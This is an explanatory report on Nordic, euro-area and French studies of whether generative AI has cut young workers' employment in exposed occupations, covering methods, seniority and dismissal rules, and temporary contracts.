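After ChatGPT, adverts for exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home fell by a further 21% or so relative to less exposed ones, while adverts for exposed jobs suited to remote work hardly changed. Remote work therefore cannot explain this fall.

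Adverts do not show who gets the job, however. A firm may advertise as often as before but choose more experienced applicants.

### Employment within the same firm

Swedish employers report every salary payment to the tax authority each month. Lodefalk and colleagues linked the reports from January 2019 through June 2025 to each worker's age and occupation. They then applied the within-firm comparison that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had used on American payrolls to each of six age groups.

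The table shows how employment in exposed occupations changed relative to other occupations at the same employer. The last column gives the change that would have occurred by early 2025 if the trend from 2019 to 2021 had continued.

| Age | Average since ChatGPT | First half of 2025 | Earlier trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −1.0% | −5.5% | +0.4% |
| 26–30 | 0.0% | −4.9% | +0.7% |
| 31–34 | +0.8% | −1.3% | +1.0% |
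| 35–40 | +0.3% | −0.9% | +0.7% |
| 41–49 | +0.2% | −0.4% | +1.3% |
| Over 50 | +1.0% | +1.3% | +1.9% |

The average for the youngest group is small because there was almost no gap in 2023. The gap was 2.9% in the first half of 2024 and had nearly doubled a year later.

In Sweden, workers aged 26 to 30 lost almost as much as those aged 22 to 25. In the American payroll data, the loss was much smaller above 25 and not statistically significant. Swedes finish university late, at a median age of 27 or 28, so many new graduates are in the older group. The Swedish loss therefore also fell on people near the start of their careers.

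Since ChatGPT's release, the loss has averaged 1.6% for young women and 0.7% for young men, partly because women more often work in exposed office jobs. For example, 82% of payroll administrators are women, and by early 2025 the number of them aged 22 to 25 had fallen to about 60% of its October 2022 level.

The 5.5% figure comes from a logarithmic scale that gives small employers heavy weight, so it is not the share of young people's exposed jobs that disappeared. Many Swedish employers have no young staff in exposed occupations, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. On that scale, losing one young worker changes an employer's figure by 0.69 if it had one and by 0.05 if it had 20. In the raw totals, the number of young people in exposed occupations fell by 44% between October 2022 and early 2025, and the number in other occupations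 fell by 11%.

### Hires, dismissals and the seniority law

Lodefalk and colleagues list the seniority law among other possible reasons for the gap between age groups. If AI reduced the need for office staff of all ages equally, a firm that cut a tenth of its programmers would normally have to start with the newest, so young people would lose more jobs than their older colleagues. The comparison within firms does not rule this out, because a cut confined to office staff looks the same as an effect of AI exposure. In an interview with Jobylon, a recruitment software company, co-author Lydia Löthman also suggested that demand may be falling more broadly, with the seniority principle concentrating the loss on the young.

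In a later article, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues followed people as they joined and left payrolls, and found that the decline came almost entirely from reduced hiring. If the order of dismissal were the main cause, young people should instead be losing jobs they already have. The change in separations among 22- to 25-year-olds was about a quarter as large as the fall in hires. If separations rose by that amount, they account for about a fifth of the jobs young people lost, and some of those separations were resignations. The order of dismissal can therefore have directly caused only a small part of the loss.

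Seniority rules may have indirectly reduced entry-level hiring. A firm that has little say over whom it dismisses has reason to be cautious about whom it hires. Employees who change firms also start at the bottom of a new seniority list, so those in uncertain occupations may stay where they are, leaving fewer vacancies for newcomers.

American firms cut hiring in much the same way without a seniority law, so the pattern does not require one. The size of the Swedish loss is not evidence that the law matters either, because the latest American estimate from the same kind of within-firm comparison is close to it, at about 5%. However, the two studies define exposed occupations differently, and the American estimate is not statistically significant.

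A 24-year-old who is dismissed in Sweden gets at least a month's notice on full pay, but someone who can't get hired may not have worked long enough to qualify even for unemployment insurance. Lodefalk and colleagues warn that the social insurance system may largely miss this second group.

### Earlier trends and out-of-date occupation codes

The Swedish comparison assumes parallel trends, an assumption that statistical tests reject for all six age groups in the years before ChatGPT. The samples are so large, with about 12 million observations for the youngest group alone, that even small differences lead to rejection. But the differences before ChatGPT, which ranged from −1.6% to +1.3%, were as large as the average changes after it.

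Employment of workers over 50 in exposed jobs was already rising relative to other jobs, and that trend alone would have produced a larger gain than the 1.3% observed. The gain is therefore not good evidence that AI helped experienced Swedes. Among people aged 22 to 30, the earlier trend was slightly upward, so it cannot explain their loss. Lodefalk and colleagues also reran the analysis as if AI had arrived in July 2022. Young workers' relative employment dipped by 1.3% in the second half of that year, recovered in 2023 and fell sharply only in 2024.

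The timing of that fall is a separate problem because the researchers' occupation records end in 2023. They gave each worker in 2024 and 2025 the most recent occupation on file, so a student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 still counts as a shop assistant.

Suppose a firm has 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and during 2024 each group loses 30 people and gains 30. Three of the new recruits to exposed jobs had less exposed student jobs in 2023, and the records still count them under those jobs. The firm has 100 people in each group, as before, but the records show 97 in exposed jobs and 103 in others, an apparent relative fall of about 6%.

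Such errors would appear from 2024, grow each year and affect mainly people in their twenties, because older workers seldom move from student jobs into professions. The measured loss has the same timing and age pattern. Out-of-date records would also make firms appear to hire fewer young people into exposed jobs, so they may affect the evidence on hires.

The example suggests that such errors would widen the measured gap between age groups, though Lodefalk and colleagues believe they would narrow it. They also point out that only 5–8% of workers in most age groups change occupation each year. But that is as large as the effect they are trying to measure, and the rate is probably higher among people leaving education.

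A related error probably works in the other direction, because the analysis leaves out workers with no occupation on file, whose share rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Of the young people who first appeared in the records in 2023, only 13% were in exposed jobs, compared with 28% of all workers. If later entrants are similar, most of the missing people are in less exposed jobs, and including them would make the loss in exposed jobs look larger. It is unclear which of the two errors is bigger. In a statement from Örebro University, Lodefalk called the results preliminary.

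### Denmark: people who use AI at work

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used two surveys of about 25,000 Danes on their use of AI chatbots, rather than exposure scores, and linked the answers to official records of pay and employment. According to *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026), Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who had adopted chatbots with people who had not, and found no effect on earnings or employment. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%.

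This comparison covers people who already have jobs, so on its own it misses graduates whom firms did not hire. But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at young workers across the economy and at their workplaces. They found that employment of young, early-career Danes had declined much as in the United States, and that AI adoption at workplaces did not drive the decline.

The Danish result is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, because it is based on actual adoption. It could still miss effects outside the firms that adopt AI. Hernæs and Kostøl mention that a firm without chatbots may lose business to a rival that uses them, and that young people may avoid occupations they expect AI to take over. Firms may also have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI they had not yet bought.

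### Finland: the same method, no loss

Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen applied the American within-firm method to Finnish income records, which cover the whole population. They found no loss of employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. If anything, their employment rose slightly in the more exposed occupations. An earlier Finnish study by the same economists, which compared whole occupations instead of jobs within firms, had also found no effect on employment or wages.

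The Finnish and Swedish studies use nearly the same method, so method cannot easily explain why they disagree. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted the Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, and adopted the exposure measure that the Finnish researchers prefer, but the Swedish decline hardly changed. They suggest that Finnish firms may use AI less, or that vocational training may lead young Finns into less exposed first jobs, but they have not tested either explanation.

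### Norway: software developers and everyone else

Hernæs and Kostøl used monthly employer reports on the whole Norwegian private sector up to February 2026, eight months beyond the Swedish data. They divided occupations into fifths by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Among workers of all ages, employment had grown by 0.1% since October 2022 in the most exposed fifth and by 0.3% in the least exposed.

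Individual occupations in Norway look quite different. The number of software developers aged 21 to 30, relative to the population of that age, fell by about 18%, while the number of older developers mostly grew or held steady. The number of young customer service agents also fell relative to that of older colleagues, though by less. These two occupations alone would suggest that Norway resembles the United States.

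Across all occupations, however, employment of people aged 21 to 30 grew about 2% more in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error from −2% to +7%. A comparison within firms found about 1% more growth, and hiring showed no clear relation to exposure. Software developers and customer service agents are only a small part of the most exposed fifth, which also includes many general office clerks and sales representatives.

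The estimate of zero effect is less precise than its margin of error suggests, because Norwegian jobs more and less exposed to AI had followed different trends even before ChatGPT. Hernæs and Kostøl calculated that if later differences unrelated to AI were as large as the largest earlier one, the effect on 21- to 30-year-olds could be anywhere from a 38% fall to a 74% rise. The Norwegian study therefore found no sign of a general loss, but does not rule one out.

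A separate analysis of 22- to 25-year-olds in full-time jobs at larger private firms is more worrying. Employment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI moved together until early 2025. Employment in the most exposed then began to fall behind, and by February 2026 the gap was about 30%. The average gap over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was only about 3% and not statistically significant. The evidence of widening is based on ten months of data from a small group of firms, so Hernæs and Kostøl treat it as an emerging pattern rather than an established effect.

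They also ranked occupations by automated use of Claude. The youngest workers in the highest-ranked occupations began to fall behind more visibly in the second half of 2025. The result is not statistically significant, but it agrees with the American finding on automated use.

### Why the Nordic results differ

The table sets out the main findings.

| Country | Comparison | Result for young workers |
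|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Most exposed quarter of occupations and the rest, same employer | Ages 22–25: −5.5% by early 2025, −1.0% on average |
| Finland | More and less exposed fifths, same firm | No loss, perhaps a slight gain |
| Norway | Most and least exposed fifths, same firm | Ages 21–30: about +1% on average; ages 22–25: about −3% on average, about −30% by February 2026 |
| Denmark | Chatbot users and non-users | Decline early in careers, not driven by AI adoption |

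Employment protection explains little of the split. Norway has strong protection and has seen no general loss of employment among young people. Their employment has clearly fallen in the United States, which has very little protection, and it has also fallen in Denmark, where dismissal is known to be relatively easy. Stricter protection may still make firms more cautious about hiring when AI arrives. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study of 39 countries in which AI exposure reduced job adverts more where protection was stricter.

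Interest rates do not fit the pattern well either. Norway's central bank began raising its rate from zero in September 2021 and reached 4.5% by January 2024. Sweden's Riksbank started later, peaked at 4.0% and began cutting in May 2024. If expensive credit were the main reason young people lost exposed jobs, those losses should have appeared in Norway at least as early as in Sweden. But the two economies may have differed in other ways, such as how much their technology firms had expanded during the pandemic. Hernæs and Kostøl say that none of the Nordic studies can strictly separate AI from such influences.

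Part of the disagreement comes from comparing figures for different periods. The Swedish 5.5% is for the first half of 2025, while the Norwegian estimate for 21- to 30-year-olds is an average over more than three years. The Swedish averages, −1.0% at ages 22 to 25 and zero at ages 26 to 30, are within the Norwegian margin of error. The two methods weigh small employers differently, so the comparison is rough, but on average the countries may not differ much.

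In early 2025, however, the gap at ages 22 to 25 was already 5.5% in Sweden but had barely opened in Norway. The occupation codes could explain the difference. Norwegian employers report each employee's occupation every month, so a student who becomes a programmer is counted as one straight away. If Lodefalk and colleagues repeat their analysis with Swedish occupation codes for 2024 and 2025, they can tell how much of the Swedish gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers.

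## France and the euro area since 2022: temporary contracts and AI

When Swedish firms cut permanent jobs, a seniority rule largely determines who leaves. In much of the euro area, many young people start work on temporary contracts. Spanish firms cut jobs in 2008 and 2009 mainly by letting such contracts expire, and firms could do the same if AI takes over part of the work.

The evidence so far points to a milder effect. Young people's employment in the euro area has mostly moved with the economy since 2023, except in information and communication, where it has fallen much further than the sector's output would explain. In France, firms have sharply cut permanent hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, but fewer young people have left such jobs. No published study appears to have measured whether firms are also renewing fewer temporary contracts.

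### Young people and the business cycle

The youth unemployment rate in the euro area was 15.1% in the first quarter of 2026, 0.6 percentage points above the 2023 average, according to *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand* (Chaloupka and Dias da Silva, 2026) in the European Central Bank's Economic Bulletin. Over the three years to early 2026, the rate for all workers fell by 0.3 points to 6.3%. Youth unemployment rose from 2.1 to 2.4 times the overall rate. About a third of that increase comes from the fall in overall unemployment, since the ratio would have been 2.3 if the overall rate had stayed at 6.6%.

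The youth unemployment rate also leaves out young people who stopped looking for work. The share of 15- to 24-year-olds in the labour force fell by 0.8 points over the three years, while the share among all adults rose by about as much. Unemployment among 25- to 29-year-olds barely changed, going from 8.9% to 9.0%, and their employment has recently grown faster.

Since young people usually lose more than others when the economy slows, Chaloupka and Dias da Silva tested whether youth employment had been weaker than economic growth would predict. They used a version of Okun's law, a rule of thumb that links growth in output to growth in jobs:

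employment growth = a + b × output growth + c × last quarter's employment growth + d × last quarter's output growth + residual

The researchers estimated a, b, c and d from data for 2008 to early 2026. The residual is the part of employment growth that the equation does not predict. If the equation predicts that youth employment will grow by 0.3% in a quarter, given current output, but it falls by 0.1%, the residual is −0.4 percentage points. Weak demand reduces output and employment together, so the residual stays near zero. If software lets firms produce as much with fewer juniors, youth employment falls while output does not, and the residual turns negative.

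For young workers as a whole, the residual was strongly positive in 2022 and 2023 and has been slightly negative since late 2024. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva consider this broadly in line with a normal cycle, in which employers slowed hiring after a period of unusually fast hiring.

Young people fare badly even in a normal economic cycle. The equation for young workers reflects their own record since 2008, including the slump when Spanish firms shed their temporary staff. A residual near zero therefore means young people are about as vulnerable to a slowdown as before.

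The test could also miss an effect of AI. In the American payroll records, growth in other occupations offset most of young workers' losses in exposed ones, and a similar shift in the euro area would hardly change a figure for all young workers. The data used to estimate the equation include the years since ChatGPT's release, so a steady loss caused by AI would partly count as normal.

### Information and communication

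Chaloupka and Dias da Silva repeated the test by sector, using each sector's own output. The table shows how the number of workers aged 15 to 24 changed between early 2023 and early 2026 in the three sectors with the most knowledge-intensive office work.

| Sector | Change in young employment | Compared with what the sector's output predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | −18.6% | Much weaker |
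| Professional services | −5.3% | Weaker from 2024, now closer to normal |
| Financial services | −3.1% | Weaker from 2024, now about normal |

Youth employment in manufacturing and other industry has also fallen recently by more than output predicts, although factory work is among the least exposed to AI chatbots. Such a shortfall can therefore have causes other than AI.

Two national sources support the result for information and communication. The French statistical office, Insee (2026), finds that employment in computer programming in France and the United States began to fall about two years ago, while the industry's value added was rising. Young entrants seem to bear most of the decline in both countries. In Ireland, technology employment fell by more than 20% among 15- to 29-year-olds and grew by 12% among those aged 30 to 59, according to a government report described in Gizmodo's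 *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. Irish sectors with little exposure to AI had no such gap between age groups.

A hiring freeze after the technology boom could also explain a fall among juniors, but it is less likely to explain a 12% rise in older workers in the same sector.

Young graduates in the euro area are also unusually pessimistic about finding work. In October 2025 the ECB asked people whether it was a better or worse time to look for a job than a year earlier. Among young people with a degree and no job, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 23 percentage points. They mostly blamed a lack of suitable openings. Young people without degrees were less negative about finding work, though the two groups had similar views on pay and the general economy. In Spain after 2008, by contrast, the less educated lost most. But since mid-2025, employment of graduates of all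 ages in the euro area has been stronger than output predicts, so any lasting loss is probably limited to those starting out.

Chaloupka and Dias da Silva conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute the weakness to generative AI or remote work. They cite research finding that European firms that invest in AI report faster employment growth, and that occupations more exposed to AI gained employment share between 2011 and 2019. The first finding may only mean that growing firms can afford to invest. The second concerns earlier kinds of AI, which did little of the drafting and coding that firms give to juniors.

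### Permanent jobs in France

In *Generative AI*, a French study published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared hires and departures of young people in more and less exposed occupations. Their co-author Marco Palladino is first author of the longer working paper, which Meng and Chen cite as finding that both hires and terminations had fallen.

According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers used administrative records on permanent contracts of people aged 21 to 29 from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in the occupational catalogue of France Travail, the public employment service. The rating accounted for the expertise each task requires, whether it requires physical presence, and how much it depends on human contact. Word-processing operators, translators, journalists and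 managers who carry out economic or financial studies were among the most exposed.

| Change from November 2022 to March 2026, ages 21–29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ended | −23% | −6% |

In the most exposed occupations, firms now make about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. Youth employment there has fallen much less than hiring, because fewer young people are leaving too. If employers in these occupations used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, they would now hire 72 and lose 77, a net loss of five. In the least exposed occupations, employers would go from the same starting point to hiring 92.5 and losing 94. Newcomers to the most exposed occupations therefore have 28% fewer openings, even though the number of young people working there changes little from year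 to year.

The falls in hiring and departures reinforce each other. Firms have fewer posts to refill when fewer people leave, and employees have less reason to resign when few firms are hiring. New recruits are also among the most likely to leave, so a cut in hiring reduces departures a little later. The figures don't show which fall came first. American payroll records also show fewer hires and fewer separations. Employment protection is much weaker in the United States, so the pattern can arise without French employment law.

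Measuring from November 2022 probably makes the fall look larger, because firms in the euro area were hiring young people unusually fast that year. Departures may also have been high, since Merlin (2026), in *Voluntary resignations and compulsory redundancies*, found that more young people in France had since 2020 left permanent contracts in their first working years. Part of the decline could therefore be a return to normal. That alone would not explain why exposed occupations fell so much further than others, unless they had also boomed more.

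### Did AI cause the French decline?

Bergeaud and colleagues also used a Banque de France survey to compare firms by AI use, and found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive use and other firms. This resembles the Danish result, but total employment can hide a cut in junior hiring, as it did at firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot.

French firms also seem to have been slow to adopt AI. In a survey of 4,968 firms in 12 euro-area countries at the end of 2025, French firms reported significantly less AI use than firms elsewhere, and differences in size and industry did not explain the gap (Banque de France, *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?*, 2026). Genre and Parpais report from a survey of some 7,000 firms that, by early 2026, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions.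 On average, the firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

If firms expect most of the effect on jobs to come later, current use of AI can hardly explain a 28% fall in hiring. Firms may be hiring less in anticipation of that effect. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a speaker argued that firms naturally begin by limiting recruitment while a technology is immature, so young people feel the effect first. Other causes are equally possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) reports signs of a slowdown in young people's employment but says the total effect of AI cannot yet be determined. It adds that some employers use AI as a pretext for redundancies they would have made for other reasons.

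Remote work is one of those other possible causes. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links the French decline to the fact that jobs people can do from home tend to be easier to automate. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of remote work and AI, as in the American data.

France's youth unemployment rate rose by 2.8 points in 2025, to 21.5%, according to OFCE (2026), a French economic research institute. The rate rose mainly because the share of young people in the labour force grew by 1.9 points, while the share with a job grew by 0.4 points. Unemployment can rise in this way whether or not AI has removed any jobs.

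### Employment protection and job adverts

AI could reduce hiring more where employment protection is strict. Suppose a firm is considering hiring an analyst who would bring in €1,500 a year more than they cost to employ. Recruitment and training cost €3,000, so the firm would gain €1,500 over the first three years. It suspects that AI will be able to do the job after that. If it can, and dismissing the analyst costs more than €1,500, the firm will have lost money by hiring them.

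At the Spanish rate for unfair dismissal, 33 days' wages per year of service, dismissing the analyst after three years would cost the firm €5,940. Recruiting is then worthwhile only if the firm puts the chance of having to dismiss the analyst below about 25%. If dismissal costs one month's pay, or about €1,800, the limit rises to about 83%. A firm that puts the chance at 40% would recruit under the second rule but not the first, even though AI has not yet replaced anyone. Profits after the third year would raise both limits, but the gap between them would remain.

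The main evidence for such an effect comes from Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London and Daniel Carey of the AI Objectives Institute, who analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts from 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release. Adverts fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, such as basic administration and data entry (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). The fall was larger in countries with stricter employment protection, and the researchers suggest the same reason as in the example. It was smaller in countries with better digital infrastructure. King's gives no figure for either difference.

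The comparison between countries is weak evidence about the effect of the law. The hundreds of millions of adverts come from only 39 sets of national rules, and countries with strict protection also differ from the rest in growth, interest rates and mix of industries. A single score for protection can also mislead, as it did for France and Spain before 2008. The Nordic studies do not fully fit the pattern either, since Norway has strict protection and no general loss of young people's jobs.

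Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Meng and Chen grouped American workplaces by state and sector and split the groups at the median rate of union membership before ChatGPT. Since 2022, young workers in exposed industries have lost about 20% relative to other workers where membership was above the median, and 15% where it was below. Unions often defend seniority, so the result is consistent with protection shifting the loss onto newcomers. But the median was only 4.9%, and Meng and Chen ran the test after they knew their main results. They found no difference between states that forbid compulsory union fees and the others. In Germany, robots harmed young entrants less in regions with more union members.

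The number of adverts is also a poor measure of the number of jobs. One advert can cover several posts, and a firm may fill a post without advertising it or advertise it and hire nobody. The 6.1% covers openings for all ages, so it is weak evidence about newcomers. Advert data also exclude departures. If employees resign less often, as in France, firms advertise fewer replacements even when they want the same number of staff.

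Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI can do. If AI takes over the routine part of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. For example, a human resources specialist no longer handles paperwork and spends the time on difficult staff disputes. Pay falls when AI takes over the specialised part, as with junior software engineers. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the pay rise was slight in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Higher pay may be bad news for new entrants, because they are the least likely to have the expertise the remaining work requires.

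### What happened to temporary contracts?

The firm in the example can avoid costly dismissal by offering the analyst a one-year contract, then renewing it or letting it expire once the firm knows more about what AI can do. Strict protection of permanent staff may therefore lead firms to replace permanent jobs for newcomers with temporary ones rather than hire fewer people.

The experience of 2008 suggests instead that temporary workers would lose their jobs first. In the model of Bentolila and colleagues, temporary workers have to be more productive than permanent ones to keep their jobs. So if software lowers the value of junior work, some juniors who would keep their jobs on permanent contracts would lose them on temporary ones.

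The French study covers only permanent contracts, so it cannot show which of these has happened. This is a large gap, because about 85% of new hires in France were on temporary contracts before the financial crisis. A similar study of permanent contracts in 2008 and 2009 would have missed almost all of the job losses.

Suppose firms in exposed occupations used to hire 1,000 young people a year, 200 of them on permanent contracts. If permanent hiring falls by 28%, they hire 144 on permanent contracts. The change in total hiring then depends on whether they cut, keep or increase the 800 temporary hires.

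| | Permanent hires | Temporary hires | All hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Temporary contracts replace the lost permanent ones | 144 | 856 | 1,000 |
| Firms cut both by 28% | 144 | 576 | 720 |
| Firms halve temporary hiring | 144 | 400 | 544 |

In the first case, young people have as many openings as before but less job security, and they would be the easiest to let go in the next recession. In the last case, they have lost nearly half their openings, and only 56 of the 456 missing hires show up in the French figures.

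The ECB analysis cannot fill the gap either. It counts employed young people by sector rather than occupation and does not separate permanent from temporary staff. Meng and Chen note that their American sources do not record contract renewals. They argue that researchers need data on renewals and on why jobs end to tell how employers are adjusting.

A proper test would follow temporary contracts in AI-exposed and other occupations, before and after 2022, and record whether the firm renewed each one, made it permanent or let it expire. It would compare young temporary workers with older ones, because a general slowdown in exposed occupations would hit both. It would count days worked as well as contracts, since one person on four three-month contracts appears as four hires. Separating the effect of AI from that of weak demand would require data on which firms had adopted AI before they made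 these decisions. France already has some of this data, because Bergeaud and colleagues could draw on both hiring records and a survey of firms' AI use.

CEPS's *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program* describes the Brussels think tank's plans to repeat the American payroll study with 2021–2025 records from Acerta, a human resources company, and to assess whether European labour rules soften the effect. The answer will depend on whether the study can distinguish permanent from temporary contracts, because rules that protect permanent staff may push newcomers into temporary jobs.
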